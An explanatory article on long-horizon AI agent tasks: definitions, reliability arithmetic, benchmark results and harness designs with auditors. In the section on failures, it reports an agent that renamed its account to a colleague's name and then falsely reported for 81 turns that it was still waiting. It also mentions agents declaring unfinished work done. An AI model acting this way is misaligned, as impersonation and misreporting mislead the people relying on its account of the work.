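# Long-horizon problems for AI agents: long unsupervised work, large specifications and goals not fully known at the start

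## What makes a task a long-horizon problem

A long-horizon problem is a task that an AI agent works on alone for a long time, that takes a lot of explaining, and whose desired outcome is not fully known at the start. Examples include planning a house renovation and surveying the research on a subject that the person asking does not yet know well.

The term comes from research on AI agents, which people now give whole jobs as well as single questions. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual users of Codex, the company's coding agent, had given it at least one job estimated to take a person more than eight hours.

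An agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools, reads the results and chooses what to do next. The model itself only generates text, so it needs a harness, the software that runs its tools, stores its notes and determines when it stops. For example, if a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest train from Lyon to Turin on Friday, the model writes a search request, and the harness runs the search and returns the page. The model then reads the prices and requests a second site, and the process continues until there is an answer. A run is one such attempt, from the instruction to the delivered result, and can take three steps or several thousand.

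Papers differ slightly on whether the harness is part of the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, treats the two separately because those papers repeatedly find that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can finish, and that the same model finishes longer tasks in a better harness.

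The specification is everything the user communicates about the task, including goals, limits, sources, methods, the form of the result and when to report back. For buying a train ticket, it is a single line. For building a new mobile app, it can run to pages and may include check-ins, planned points where the agent stops or reports so that the user can correct it.

### The three features

In January 2026, Petridis, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined long-horizon problems by three features in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*. An AI works on such a problem "for an extended period of time on its own", and the user has to communicate a significant amount of information. The problem also often involves a fair amount of ambiguity, in that "the desired outcome may not be completely known at the onset". The researchers had asked 16 professionals to describe a project once for a human colleague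 and once for an AI, and they used the term for the kind of work these documents handed over.

People can usually fix a bad instruction to a chatbot by reading the answer a few seconds later and rephrasing. Petridis and colleagues point out that this loop breaks down when a result arrives only after hours. Working unsupervised is therefore as important to a long-horizon task as working for hours. An agent that works from morning to night while someone corrects it every few minutes is doing a series of short tasks.

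A large specification covers what the user wants and how the user expects the work to proceed. A one-line prompt is enough for translating a paragraph, but not for "write me a new mobile app", at least if the user has a particular app in mind. The size of a specification is the amount the agent needs to know, which can be far more than the user types. The one-line app request is therefore still a task with a large specification, most of which is missing. This is called underspecification, which means that information needed for success is absent from the specification, although the user has it or could find it. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents cope with such gaps, gives the example of a request to book "a reasonable flight" with no budget. The user knows the budget or could quickly work it out, so the agent could get it by asking.

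Questions don't help in the same way when the user has not made up their mind. An undetermined goal is a part of the outcome that the user has not yet settled. For example, someone redoing a kitchen may not know whether they want an open room or a closed one until they have seen both drawn. If the agent asks, the user may answer "I don't know, show me", which is a good answer but doesn't tell the agent which one to choose. The word "ambiguity" in the definition could cover both missing information and undetermined goals, but the remark about the outcome not being known fits undetermined goals better. That remark adds the most to the definition, because missing information is already part of what makes a specification hard to write.

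### Narrower meanings of "long-horizon"

Most researchers who write about long-horizon agents mean something smaller than this. They mean length, and they differ on what to measure.

The most common way to measure a task's horizon is by its number of steps. Chen and colleagues define it as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions needed to get from the starting state to completion. They distinguish this from two properties that are often given the same label: long context, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and long-term memory, whether information survives from one step or session to a later one. A model with a short context can work through a thousand-step task if the harness keeps summarising what has happened so far, though the summaries may leave out something important.

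The survey defines a task as a desired end state together with a checkable criterion for completion, such as resolving a particular reported fault in a program. A renovation whose owner has not decided what to build has no such criterion yet. The survey and the DeepMind definition therefore use the same term for different sets of problems, and the survey's findings about long-horizon tasks do not automatically apply to problems where the goal is still open.

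Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, measure a task's length by the minimum number of effective actions an optimal agent would need, which they write as $H^*$. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an $H^*$ of 8: search, filter by price, sort by rating and so on to the checkout. By this measure, a simple errand is still a short task even if an agent takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at one part.

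Pu and colleagues describe a long-horizon workflow as taking "dozens to hundreds of sequential actions across multiple stages", with a person available to answer the agent's questions. They note that each question interrupts the person's other work and halts the agent until the reply comes, and that too many questions reduce the person's confidence in the agent. This is close to the first part of the DeepMind definition, since in practice work usually goes unsupervised because supervision is burdensome, and seldom because it is impossible. But Pu and colleagues make their test cases by deleting pieces from complete instructions, so the missing answer always exists somewhere, and the design does not cover goals that are still undetermined.

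Task length can also be measured in hours of human work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in hours a human expert would need, that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. This makes success easier to measure, but it also means that the measure doesn't cover tasks with unsettled goals. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) warned that a 50% time horizon does not mean that people can delegate every task below that length. Some tasks are worth automating only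 if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

The survey *Work Agents* (2026) distinguishes research on sustaining many steps from research on working towards a delegated objective. It defines a "work agent" by the objective and by whether the outcome meets the requirements, regardless of how long the agent runs. The term therefore covers part of what Petridis and colleagues call long-horizon, but without duration as a criterion.

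### When clocks and counts disagree

A task can be long by one of these measures and short by another, and this happens often enough that the choice of measure matters.

People most often confuse human working time with agent running time. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how long Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was a little over 45 minutes in early January 2026. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of that period, could complete tasks that take a human nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. These figures can both be right because METR's measures task difficulty by human working time, and agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. In daily use, running times are also shorter because people interrupt Claude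 Code and it stops to ask questions.

A task can be called long-horizon because it takes a long time to run. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) gave OpenAI's agent an empty project folder and told it to build a design tool. The agent ran for about 25 hours without interruption, went through about 13 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and produced about 30,000 lines of code. Running time depends on the model, the harness and the reasoning setting, which Choi had at "Extra High", so a different agent could finish the same job much faster, even though the job would be no easier to describe.

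The number of steps is also a poor measure of a task's other long-horizon features. Wang, Wen and colleagues discuss a run in a simulated software company in which the agent had to ask a colleague, through the office chat, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything. Failed attempts also inflate the count, so a task that requires twenty operations can take eighty.

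Because no single count works, Wang and colleagues call a task long-horizon when its outcome materially depends on retaining earlier state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from problems across repeated interactions. In *SkillHorizon*, a set of test tasks in simulated business settings, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) likewise look for work in which later activities depend on earlier outputs and on changes to shared records.

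A task can take a long time without being a long-horizon problem if its parts don't depend on one another. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise a thousand unrelated reports, one paragraph each. A single agent may need many hours and will take thousands of steps, and a person would need weeks. But a thousand agents could each summarise one report at the same time, and a mistake in one summary doesn't affect the others. The user can read the first five, fix the instruction and start again with little work lost. METR similarly treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a real multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

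Not everybody counts this way. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang and colleagues lengthen some of their test tasks by bundling independent ones, and they give the horizon of a bundle of $s$ tasks as

$$H^*_{\text{breadth}}(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{s}H^*_i+\varepsilon(s)$$

where $H^*_i$ is the minimum number of actions for task $i$ and $\varepsilon(s)$, which is zero or more, is the extra work of managing several goals at once. If each summary takes three actions (open the report, read it, write the paragraph), a thousand of them have a horizon of 3,000 plus $\varepsilon$. METR would call that three. The disagreement is smaller than the numbers suggest, though. When a robot arm has to stack some cubes and then line up some spheres, it must check that the second job has not knocked over the first, and that checking is what $\varepsilon$ stands for. For the summaries $\varepsilon$ is close to zero.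 Ask for a thousand summaries that use the same terms throughout and add up to one argument, and it grows quickly, because now each paragraph constrains the others.

"Long unsupervised work" is best understood as a long series of steps that depend on earlier ones, during which correction is rare or difficult. The number of hours a task takes is a rough sign of this.

### Three scales, eight combinations

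Each feature varies in degree, and each can be high while the others are low. The table splits each of the three scales into low and high and gives an everyday task for every combination.

| Long unsupervised work | Large specification | Goal not fully known | Everyday task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Translate a paragraph into Spanish |
| Yes | No | No | Find and fix the fault that makes a home server crash every few days |
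| No | Yes | No | Fill in a visa application from a folder of personal papers |
| No | No | Yes | Suggest a name for a new café |
| Yes | Yes | No | Move a firm's payroll records to new software, following a written rule for every field |
| Yes | No | Yes | Dig through public archives for something about our street worth writing up |
| No | Yes | Yes | Draft a wedding speech from ten pages of notes about the couple |
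| Yes | Yes | Yes | Research and plan a major home renovation |

One participant in the study by Petridis and colleagues chose the renovation as his project. Its long-horizon features have different sources. The work is long because building rules, costs and layout all affect one another. The specification is large because the owner knows a great deal that no website contains, such as which walls they would be sorry to lose. The goal stays partly open until the owner has seen some options with prices.

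A task's goal can also become more or less settled during the work. Once the owner has chosen a layout and approved a list of materials, the remaining work resembles the payroll job, which is long and detailed but settled. The reverse is also common. A person may ask for a visa form and learn halfway through that two kinds of visa would suit them, so they now have a decision to make that they didn't have at the start.

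### A literature review as the running example

The running example here comes from Petridis and colleagues. A user asks an AI research assistant for a literature review on how orchestrating crowd workers resembles and differs from orchestrating AI agents in large systems. Crowd workers are people who do small pieces of a larger job, typically online and for pay. Orchestration means dividing the job, assigning the pieces, checking the results and combining them.

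Once the user sends the request, one or more agents spend many minutes or hours planning the review, searching for papers, discarding the irrelevant ones and combining the rest into a text. Unlike the thousand summaries, these stages depend on each other. The search terms determine which papers the agents find, the papers suggest the themes, and the themes become the outline. If the first search misses a branch of the literature, every later stage will miss it too, though the finished review may still read smoothly.

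The request fits in one sentence, but the agent needs a longer specification to carry it out. It needs to know which paper collections to search, what to do if it can't access one of them, and how to treat preprints, which are papers posted before a journal or conference has accepted them. It also needs to know how deep the review should go, what tone to use, and whether to work out themes before writing an outline. A user who has written reviews before could answer most of these questions if asked, so leaving the answers out of the request is underspecification. Very few people would think of all of them unprompted, which is one reason Petridis and colleagues propose that agents first show users rough drafts and small test runs.

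The user cannot, however, list the themes in advance, because the similarities and differences are what they want to learn. The reading may show that the two fields' most useful lessons for each other are about catching bad work, and the user may then prefer a whole review on that. Asking at the start could not have revealed this preference, because the user did not have it yet.

When a user doesn't say whether a review should include preprints, they may have forgotten to mention a rule, such as their department's policy of never citing unpublished work. Or they may have no view until the agent finds several preprints that are plainly relevant, and the choice then affects what kind of review it will be. The two situations look alike to the agent.

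### What the definition leaves loose

Petridis and colleagues do not say how many hours make an extended period or how much information is significant. Their examples range from the research assistant, which works for minutes or hours, to projects that participants described as meant to occupy a new team member for a few months. Pu and colleagues give a range of dozens to hundreds of actions, but this covers only the number of steps.

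A threshold set in hours would soon be out of date, because a faster model shortens the run even if no one understands the task any better. The size of the specification and how much of the goal is unknown at the start depend much less on the model. Petridis and colleagues expect some of today's step-by-step instructions to become unnecessary as systems get better at inferring intent, but they expect users will still have to communicate the outcome they want.

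The word "often" is a bigger problem. Taken literally, it means that long-horizon problems are usually ambiguous but don't have to be, so the payroll migration would qualify. The stricter reading, which requires all three features, is more useful because a user has different ways to handle a long task when its goal is settled. If the firm can write down beforehand that every record must match and every total must agree, the migration is a well-specified task, meaning that its success can be tested by a rule fixed before the work starts. An agent can apply that rule itself, without supervision. The literature review is an open-ended task, meaning that no rule fixed beforehand can determine whether it succeeded, so somebody has to judge the result.

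A task can be open-ended whether or not its goal is known at the start. A publisher who commissions the translation of a poem may know exactly what they want, faithful and in rhyme, and still have no rule for telling a good version from a bad one. The literature review also lacks such a rule, and the person who will judge it is still working out what criteria to use.

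## How a long unsupervised run goes wrong

The simplest model of a long run uses one number, the chance $p$ that the agent gets a step right. If every step has the same chance, errors are independent and nobody repairs them, the chance of getting through $n$ steps is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without an error, and a 50% chance of finishing about 69. At 99.9%, it has a 50% chance of finishing about 693. A small gain in accuracy per step therefore lets the agent run ten times longer with the same chance of success. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue from this arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests made of short tasks can make progress seem to be slowing while the length of task that models can finish is still growing fast.

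Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used minutes of human working time instead. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, which statisticians call a constant hazard rate. Success then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays, and the agent's 50% time horizon, $T_{50}$, is its half-life:

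$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The horizon for a success rate $q$ is $\ln q/\ln 0.5$ times the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. The fit is rougher at higher success rates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a half-life curve predicts that they would be three times shorter.

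### What the formulas leave out

Both formulas assume that one error ruins the run. But an agent that reads an error message and fixes its program has lost only a little time. If it catches and repairs nine errors in ten, a 99% success rate per step works like 99.9%, and the length at which half of runs succeed rises from 69 steps to 693. People's success rates fall more slowly on long tasks than a constant half-life predicts. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a half-life would predict about 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting failed parts, though he adds that averaging over people of different skill would produce the same pattern.

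The formulas also treat errors as independent. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong over many runs of 100 steps. If the errors are scattered at random, 37% of the runs have no errors. If the agent instead misreads the instruction in one run out of a hundred and gets every step of that run wrong, 99% of the runs have no errors. The average error rate alone therefore doesn't determine how many long runs succeed.

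Mistakes at some steps also do more harm than mistakes at others. In the literature review, a wrong page number wastes a minute of the reader's time, while a poor first search damages every later stage.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has a second parameter, $k$, for how the failure rate changes as the task goes on:

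$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the scale. With $k = 1$ the curve is Ord's half-life, below 1 the failure rate falls over the task, and above 1 it rises. Hamilton's estimates were around 0.6 for agents, with little change from older models to Claude Opus 4.5, and about 0.37 for people. This makes a large difference when a task has to succeed nearly every time. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the two curves give these horizons:

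| Required success rate | Constant failure rate ($k = 1$) | Falling failure rate ($k = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% reliability, which much useful work requires, are very uncertain.

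Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the falling failure rate in METR's curves cannot establish that agents become more reliable once they are well into a task, because the curves compare different tasks rather than following one task from start to finish. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The agent then completes 45% of one-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate would predict 20% for two-hour tasks (45% squared), but the agent completes 36%, because almost all its successes at that length are on easy tasks. The failure rate therefore appears to fall even though it is constant within every task. Zhao proved that a mixture of this kind can produce METR's curve whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, and METR's reported ratios meet that condition.

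Zhao also tested whether the same steps get harder when they belong to a longer task. Each task was a chain of arithmetic steps, each multiplying the previous result by a number from one list and adding a number from another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the chain continued to step 48. With gpt-oss-20b, from another family, the success rate on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the chain grew from 48 steps to 96. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. These are small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. But the result undermines $p^n$, because $p$ can fall as $n$ grows.

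METR ran many tasks more than once, which helps to separate hard tasks from bad luck. Zhao found no evidence in those repeated runs that the failure rate fell as a task went on, and the data suggested that it rose for several leading models. This reading assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task, and the chains of sums showed that such an assumption can be wrong.

### The same tasks, made longer

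HORIZON, the set of test tasks used in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tests agents on tasks lengthened in a controlled way. Wang and colleagues began with short tasks involving websites, an operating system, databases and a pair of simulated robot arms. For the websites and the operating system, they chose tasks that GPT-5-mini had always completed, so that later failures would come from the added length.

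They lengthened tasks in two ways. One was the bundling of separate tasks described earlier, which they used for websites and robots. The other, depth extension, inserts steps that even an optimal agent cannot skip:

$$H^*_{\text{depth}}(s) = H^*_{\text{base}} + \Delta(s)$$

Here $s$ is the level of extension and $\Delta(s)$ is the number of added actions, which grows with every level. A level typically adds one or two permission checks in the operating system, and two or three filtering operations in a database. Each level keeps all the tasks of the level below and adds longer ones, so the kind of task and the scoring stay the same.

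Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. As tasks grew longer, success held steady or slipped slowly at first, then collapsed within a few levels. The collapse came earlier on websites than in the operating system and databases. With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6% on the shortest tasks to 40.7%, 25.9% and then 7.4% as they grew, and Claude's fell from 96.3% to 3.7%. If errors were independent and GPT-5-mini completed each subtask 92.6% of the time, its success rate would fall to 7.4% only after about 34 subtasks, far more than a task with three cubes on a table requires.

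The agent couldn't recover from mistakes in the robot test, which may explain part of this. It had to write its whole plan in advance, and the simulator carried out the plan without showing the agent the results. In one failed plan, the arm reached for a second cube while still holding the first. An agent that looks at the table after each move might notice such a mistake. Both models are also well behind the best of late 2026, so the levels at which they collapsed don't reliably predict where newer agents will collapse.

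### Documents that come back changed

Scoring a long piece of work normally requires a correct answer to compare it with. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoided needing a separate one by giving models pairs of instructions, the second of which undoes the first. For example, a model splits a charity's ledger into one file for each category of expense, and then, in a new session, merges the files back into date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original ledger.

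Their test, DELEGATE-52, has 310 such set-ups from 52 fields, including programming, crystallography and music notation. Each uses a real document and related files that the model doesn't need. The main experiment ran ten round trips in a row, or 20 instructions, with nobody checking in between. Each field has its own scoring program that compares meaning, so a recipe's score drops if 200 g of butter becomes 800 g, but not if it is rewritten as 0.2 kg.

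The 19 models lost half of the content on average. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, ended with scores of 80.9%, 73.1% and 71.5%. Scores after one round trip were a poor predictor of scores after ten. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after one round trip, but 48.3% and 64.1% after ten. GPT-5.4 did worse on longer documents, finishing at 91.4% with documents of about 1,000 tokens and at 59.9% with documents of about 10,000. Giving it tools for handling files and running code lowered its score in the main experiment from 71.5% to 68.3%.

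The damage behind these averages was uneven, with about 80% of the loss coming from round trips in which a document lost at least ten points at once. By the end, 55% of GPT-5.4's runs and 38% of Gemini's had included at least one such failure. Better models had these failures later and less often, but were no better at avoiding small errors. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly corrupted it without removing it, which is harder for a user to spot.

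Python was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models handling it without loss. Laban and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that models do best in fields where a program can check the result, so they can be trained on whether they were right.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification published after the study had caused some discussion, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test that does not measure task success or user satisfaction. It puts the loss for strong models at 19–34% over 20 iterations, and below 1% for Python. It adds that the tools experiment used a simple harness and that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialised software, though it gives no figures for the reduction. The objection is fair for products, but the experiment still resembles a situation in which a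 user hands over a document and doesn't look at it until the end.

### From an error to a failed run

Chen and colleagues name three typical failures of agents on long tasks: losing track of an earlier decision, drifting from the goal, and declaring a half-finished job done. Several mechanisms cause these failures.

An error does most harm when later steps depend on it. In one of HORIZON's database examples, an agent builds an intermediate table and forgets to exclude deleted records. Every later analysis uses that table, so all the totals are too high but consistent with one another. In the literature review, the agent might note early on that a study found no benefit in having workers check each other's answers, when it had found one for difficult questions. A theme, a heading and part of the conclusion may then depend on that note, and the agent has no reason to reopen the paper.

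Sinha and colleagues also found that models were more likely to make mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. This happened even when the models were given the plan and all the knowledge a task required, and only had to carry it out. Larger models were no less prone to this, but letting a model reason before answering reduced it. In DELEGATE-52, each instruction began a new session, so the models had no record of their past errors, and damage passed from one step to the next only through the document. Clearing the history therefore helps against the effect Sinha and colleagues found, but not against damage already in the document.

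An agent can also lose track of where the task stands. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "task state" for the requirements to satisfy, the actions already completed, the files produced and the facts discovered. An ordinary harness keeps all of this in one growing history, mixed in with every click and error message. In *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge which earlier steps an agent needed at various points in its runs. As the history grew from about 5 steps to about 30, the number judged relevant rose only from 1.4 to 3.0, and their share fell from 33% to 14%.

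HORIZON gives examples of agents failing to use information they already have. A shopping agent filters for new goods and, many pages later, puts a renewed item in the basket, although the instruction to buy new is still in its history. Another agent finds the figure the user wants, $365.42 for a cancelled order, but decides to visit the video games page before reporting it. It then goes back and forth until it reaches the limit of 60 steps, and never gives the answer. Ma and colleagues describe an agent that noticed a dialog box in a network analysis program wasn't responding, then kept returning to it for more than 400 steps.

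Summaries keep the history short, but whoever writes one has to guess what will matter later. A note that certain files belong to another user seems unimportant until the agent has to change the permissions on a folder. There is less evidence on how often summaries leave out something that matters later. When Shen and colleagues compared six systems of several cooperating agents, the systems that compressed their messages most also sent the largest share of irrelevant messages. Agents that had just received a job made tool errors in their first two steps up to 2.3 times as often as later, which suggests that they lacked background. Shen and colleagues think summaries also drop facts the next agent needs, but they did not count the dropped facts.

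Finally, an agent may stop before it has finished. In another HORIZON example, an agent saved a list of files to disk, saw nothing on the screen, concluded that there were no files and answered "0". Opening the saved list would have shown the mistake. In 193 runs on command-line tasks, Shen and colleagues found that checking made up at most 14% of an agent's output and came mostly at the end. The third of runs with the most checking passed 74% of the time, compared with 36% for the third with the least. This doesn't prove that checking caused the difference, since an agent that gets stuck may never have anything to check.

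### Notes, tests and audits

Zhao's chains of sums suggest splitting a long run into two short ones as a remedy. When the model received steps 25–48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24, its failure rate fell back to that of a short task. The split requires somebody to know the correct result at the halfway point.

LongHorizon-Harness does something similar for agents by dividing the work among three roles. A manager keeps a written record of the task state outside the working history, picks the next subtask and sets the criteria for accepting it. An executor carries out that subtask in a fresh context, without the history of earlier rounds. An auditor with read-only access then inspects the files or the screen and reports what is complete. A subtask the executor says it has finished counts as finished only once the auditor confirms it. The manager then updates the record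 and the next round begins, up to a limit of 25 rounds.

Ma and colleagues tested this on three sets of tasks with the model Qwen 3.7-Plus in all three roles:

| Test | Kind of task | Success without | Success with | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | Screen and command line combined | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command line | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
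| OSWorld 2.0 | Desktop work, typically 1.6 hours for a person | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many (output only) |

Claude Opus 4.7 also improved, from 20.6% to 35.3% on 34 of the OSWorld tasks. The WeaveBench comparison is the cleanest because both sides used the same model and underlying harness. On OSWorld, the baseline agent could use only the screen, while LongHorizon-Harness could also use the command line, so some of the gain may come from the extra tool.

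Two cases show how the record and the audit work. One task required before-and-after evidence of a spreadsheet repair. The ordinary agent repaired the formulas before it had finished documenting the errors, and so lost the original state. With LongHorizon-Harness, the record listed the missing evidence as an open requirement, so the next executor collected it first, and the score rose from 0.45 to 0.87. In the case of the frozen dialog box, the record listed what was still missing, and later executors found another way to get it.

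Ma and colleagues do not report separate gains for the notes, the fresh contexts and the auditing, so their results don't show which matters most. Splitting the work among several agents is not enough by itself. In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, systems with several agents went off track two to five times as often as a single agent, nearly always by repeating something already tried. An audit also can't supply an ability that the model lacks. LongHorizon-Harness helped less, and sometimes hurt, on short analytical tasks where the difficulty lay in a single step.

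### What a check needs

Each of these repairs compares the work with something already known. DELEGATE-52 can score a ledger because the original ledger is the right answer, and Zhao could restart the chain because the correct result of step 24 was available. In LongHorizon-Harness, the auditor checks the work against acceptance criteria that the manager derives from the user's request. If the manager misunderstands the request, the auditor may approve work that meets the criteria but isn't what the user asked for.

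Automatic tests have the same limit. HORIZON's database agent runs each query it writes and revises it if the database returns an error, which catches mistakes like a misspelled column name. But suppose a manager asks for a list of "churned" customers, those who have left, and the agent lists everyone who hasn't logged in for 30 days. If the firm uses a different definition, the query runs without an error and produces the wrong list. The agent can only catch this if somebody has told it the firm's definition or it knows where to find it.

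For the literature review, an auditor can confirm that every cited paper exists, that the quotations match and that the agent searched each collection on the user's list. It can also reopen the study on workers who check each other's answers, then correct the note about it. But it has nothing to compare the choice of themes with. LongHorizon-Harness lets the manager stop and ask when it needs information from the user, which works if the user already knows the answer.

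## Communicating a large specification

An auditor, whether a person or another agent, can check the work only against what the user has communicated. On a long task, the user has to communicate a lot, because the agent makes more decisions by itself and the user can't fix the request by quick trial and error.

In the literature review, the agent has to decide whether unpaid volunteers on a science project count as crowd workers, how far back to search, when to stop, and what to do when two studies disagree. The user would have a view on most of these. If each attempt takes four hours, two corrections use up a working day, so the user has to foresee misunderstandings and address them in the initial instructions. One participant in the study by Petridis and colleagues compared this to steering a Mars rover, where the driver presses left and then has 18 minutes to worry that it was the wrong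 button.

### What people write down

Participants in that study wrote some specifications for a colleague and some for an AI, and both kinds drew on the same six components:

| Component | Content | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why the project matters | Script writers often start with only a broad idea of their subject |
| Goals and success criteria | What the result should achieve | A gesture-driven instrument should suit both experienced musicians and novices |
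| Milestones and deliverables | Stages and products along the way | A literature review, then sketches and a first design |
| Working practices | How and when to report | A check-in at the next meeting, in two weeks |
| Dream scenarios | The best outcome imaginable | An instrument with endless sonic possibilities |
| Open questions | What the writer has not decided | Whether a note-taking tool should be a mobile app |

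Dream scenarios and open questions are useful in a specification even though nobody can carry them out. A dream scenario helps the reader choose when the stated goals don't settle a matter, and an open question marks a part of the outcome that the writer knows is unsettled.

### One project, described twice

Petridis and colleagues recruited 16 people at their institution: seven software engineers, six researchers and three people who work on user interfaces. All had long experience with AI, including tools that work alone for extended periods. Each participant imagined managing a team that a new member was about to join, and picked a project that would occupy the newcomer for a few months. They then spent 20 minutes writing a specification for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing one for an AI, and explained their choices in an interview. The order of the two writing tasks varied between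 participants. Petridis and colleagues described the AI to participants as competent and able to search the internet, run code and write documents, using the latest models of the time (Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5).

The AI versions averaged 346 words and the human versions 175, though lengths varied a lot from person to person (standard deviations of 220 and 132 words). The human version gives a direction and a reason for going there, and leaves the colleague to work out the route, while the AI version fixes the route in advance. Petridis and colleagues compare the two styles to a compass and railway tracks.

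One participant was planning a literature review on how technology can harm disabled people. Her instructions for a colleague explained why the review mattered, listed three stages and suggested regular meetings. Her instructions for the AI listed 15 steps that it "must follow strictly". The AI had to wait for her approval before searching, try out its categories on a few articles while she did the same by hand, then report unclear cases every five to ten articles.

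Participants added three kinds of instructions to control the AI. All 16 participants specified what it should produce, and one asked for a score from 0 to 100 for how novel their research was. Eight named the sources it should use. The man planning a home renovation listed the city's building and planning departments, recent renovations in his neighbourhood and social media posts by people who had been through the process. Many set rules for check-ins, such as a daily report on what the AI had learned and what it would do next.

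The participant who demanded daily reports also told the AI to explore as broadly as it saw fit. Petridis and colleagues found that the documents for humans did not include this permission, because the writers assumed that a colleague would feel free to explore without it.

### Four beliefs about AI

In the interviews, these differences traced back to participants' beliefs about judgment, drive, knowledge and capacity. Participants expected an AI to follow instructions literally and miss their intent. One worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose Postgres, which is powerful but takes a lot of upkeep, whereas a colleague would see that a small project needed something simpler.

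The participants worried about how to motivate a human colleague, but with an AI they worried about how to curb its drive. They thought an AI that met an ambiguity would pick one direction and "steamroll right ahead". They also thought it knew a great deal, but that its knowledge might come from the wrong sources. The participant studying disability chose the AI's background reading herself because she feared its general picture of the subject would be poor. The renovator saw no need to list sources for a human expert, since he would only hire someone who already knew to visit the planning department.

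Finally, participants treated the AI's time and attention as unlimited. One said she would never hand a colleague 5,000 files, and another planned to have pairs of agents compete to produce the result she would like best. Petridis and colleagues note that people at a large technology company rarely see what the computing costs. Participants had reasons to write more because they doubted the AI's judgment, drive and knowledge, and they saw no need to limit how much they gave it to read.

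The study shows how 16 people write and what they believe, but it is weaker evidence about what works. All of them had technical jobs at the same employer. They had 20 minutes per document, so the word counts are a poor guide to the length of a real specification, although the participants said their documents felt complete. Asking one person for two versions also encourages them to make the versions different. Most importantly, nobody gave the specifications to an agent, so the study can't show that the tracks lead to better results. The participants' beliefs are also about models from 2025.

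### What a colleague already knows

A 175-word document can work for a colleague because the colleague already knows so much. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, in *Grounding in Communication* (1991), used the term "common ground" for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and know they share. People add to it throughout a conversation. Listeners nod, look puzzled or ask "which one?", and the speaker goes on once the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. Someone writing a specification for a long run, like someone writing a letter, gets none of these signals while writing and has to put more effort into the wording.

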